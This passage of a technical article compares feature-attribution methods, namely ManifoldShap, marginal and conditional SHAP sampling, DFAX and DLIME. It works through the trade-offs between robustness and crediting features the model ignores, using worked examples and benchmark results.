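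In a study with 39 participants, people preferred the adjusted maps on all five criteria, including trust and understanding. The study used only images where the two maps visibly differed, and participants could not know what the model had used.

Training the detector took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet on four graphics cards. Like any trained classifier, it also fails on some kinds of input. Multiplying LIME's regression weights by the inlier score, and leaving the outputs unchanged, would take less computation and be a more literal form of down-weighting. But this would not help in the census example, for the same reason that narrowing LIME's kernel didn't.

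### Discarding splices outside the region

ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, keeps marginal sampling and drops the splices that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$. Its value function is

$$v_{\mathcal{Z}}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr)},$$

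where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the splice lies in $\mathcal{Z}$ and 0 otherwise. In practice:

1. Choose the reference region, for example one that holds 99.9% of real inputs, and fit a detector for it.
2. Splice the explained record with background records, as SHAP does.
3. Discard the splices that the detector flags.
4. Average the model's outputs over the rest, and put the averages into the Shapley formula.

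The model never has to run on a discarded splice, so the method can require little computation apart from the detector. However, if 89% of a coalition's splices fall outside the region, as for the tall person earlier, keeping the same number of splices takes about nine times as many attempts.

In return, ManifoldShap guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside the region, their value functions also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, however much the models differ outside it. This removes the $rB$ term from the earlier limit of $(1-r)\,\varepsilon + r B$. Marginal sampling has no such guarantee. Strictly speaking, neither does conditional sampling, because a few real inputs lie outside the region, where the models may differ by any amount.

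The guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, then 46% of the tall person's splices that pass it are still OOD. The method also can't explain a record that is itself outside the region, which at α = 0.95 excludes one real person in twenty.

Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among value functions that average the model's outputs and have this guarantee, none uses a distribution closer to that of marginal sampling. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. The smallest possible distance equals the OOD share, which is 0.89 for the tall person's mixed coalitions, so even the closest distribution is far from that of marginal sampling.

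Discarding splices therefore brings back some of the drawbacks of conditional sampling. Suppose a model outputs a person's height and ignores arm span, and we want to explain its output for someone two standard deviations above average on both. Height and arm span have their usual correlation of 0.9.

| Value function | Score for height | Score for arm span |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 2.00 | 0 |
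| ManifoldShap, 99.9% region | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| ManifoldShap, 95% region | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Conditional sampling | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The arm span gets credit because it determines which heights the detector accepts. When a splice keeps the long arms, the detector rejects short heights, so the average height of the remaining splices rises to 1.60 with the 95% region. A larger region reduces this effect but admits more outputs that were never tested against the data. In the census example, discarding the impossible records leaves exactly those that conditional sampling would have drawn, so the two methods give the same result.

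Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between robustness and what they call causal accuracy, and note that it is worst when the data occupy a thin or sparse part of the input space. They defend giving some credit to ignored features, arguing that a model that ignores a feature and one that uses it only outside the region behave identically on the data inside it. This is reasonable if the model's behaviour outside the region doesn't matter.

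### A test with two correlated features

Taufiq and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in their main simulation, where the two features have a correlation of 0.85 and the model's output equals feature 1. They computed scores for 500 random points and counted how often feature 2 had the larger absolute score.

Marginal sampling never ranked feature 2 first. Conditional sampling ranked it first for over 30% of the points, and ManifoldShap, with a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data, ranked it first for 4%. In theory, conditional sampling ranks feature 2 first whenever feature 1 is between 0 and 0.85 times feature 2, which happens 32% of the time and agrees with the observed rate.

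They then added five times feature 2 to the model, but only outside the region, and the test error remained zero. Marginal sampling now ranked feature 2 first for more than half of the points, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%, up from 4%. In theory, ManifoldShap's scores inside the region shouldn't have changed, so the increase probably comes from errors in estimating the region or from random sampling.

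ManifoldShap clearly does better here than conditional sampling on the original model and than marginal sampling on the changed one. But this test understates its errors because it counts only which feature ranks first. In the height example with the 99.9% region, arm span receives 27% of the credit but doesn't rank first, so the test would record no error.

Janzing and colleagues could also dispute how to read the second half. The changed model relies heavily on feature 2 for inputs that anyone can enter. Someone who plans to run it on new kinds of data would want to know that, and marginal sampling is the method that reveals it. The result counts against marginal sampling only if the analyst wants to explain the model's behaviour on data like the training set.

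### Scores from real records alone

Li and Ting, who reject any score that rests on altered data, offer an alternative called DFAX (Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations). It runs the classifier once on a set of real records and stores the predicted classes. The score of feature $s$ for a record $x^*$ with predicted class $y^*$ is

$$I(x^*, s) = K^s\bigl(x^* \mid \text{records predicted } y^*\bigr) - K^s\bigl(x^* \mid \text{all other records}\bigr),$$

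where $K^s$ is a kernel density estimate that looks only at feature $s$. A feature gets a high score if its value is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere. In a film review classified as positive, for instance, DFAX picked out the word "fascinating".

DFAX needs no further queries to the classifier and was the fastest method in Li and Ting's comparison, often by orders of magnitude. They tested it on ten tabular, text and image datasets. The table gives average scores for the Gaussian-kernel version and some competing methods. DLIME is a variant of LIME that fits its linear model to a cluster of real records near the one being explained.

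| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

Another test kept the 157 highest-scoring of 314 genes for each of 527 breast-tumour cells and replaced the others with random values. The classifier kept its original prediction for 95.6% of the cells when DFAX scored the genes and for 79.5% when DLIME did.

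These differences are large, but they were measured on masked inputs. The deletion and insertion tests replace features with random noise, so a ranking scores well if it predicts how the classifier responds to records that don't occur. Li and Ting themselves say this kind of knowledge has little practical use. They reply that their rule concerns how to build an explanation, not how to evaluate one, which is consistent but doesn't make the test more relevant. They also chose every method's settings by its deletion and insertion scores on a validation set, so the comparison favours methods that can adapt to this kind of masking.

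It is unclear whether DFAX explains the model at all, because two classifiers that predict the same classes on the dataset get identical scores, even if one is always barely confident and the other always certain. Li and Ting point out that an analyst can replace the predictions with the true labels and explain the data without any classifier. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, like the one they used for handwritten digits, this changes only about one label in a hundred. Its DFAX scores would be nearly the same as those of any other accurate classifier, even if the two work differently internally.

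In the census example, suppose an analyst counts an output above 0.25 as a prediction of high income. Marital status and relationship then each separate the two predicted classes perfectly. The two features get equal scores for the never-married person under every model that agrees on the real records, including the one that ignores relationship.

DFAX can also miss features that the model uses, because it examines them one at a time. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature is 1 in half of the "yes" records and half of the "no" records, so DFAX gives both features a score of zero.

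DFAX is better understood as describing which feature values are typical of a predicted class. Its test results suggest that many classifiers do respond to such values, so the description can be a useful first guess at what a model relies on. However, a high score does not prove that the model uses the feature.

DLIME stays closer to the model because it fits its regression to the model's outputs on real neighbours, but it still can't separate the effects of features that always change together. For example, the census records don't show whether a model uses marital status or relationship. To find out, an analyst has to run the model on a record of a never-married husband or inspect how the model computes its answer.
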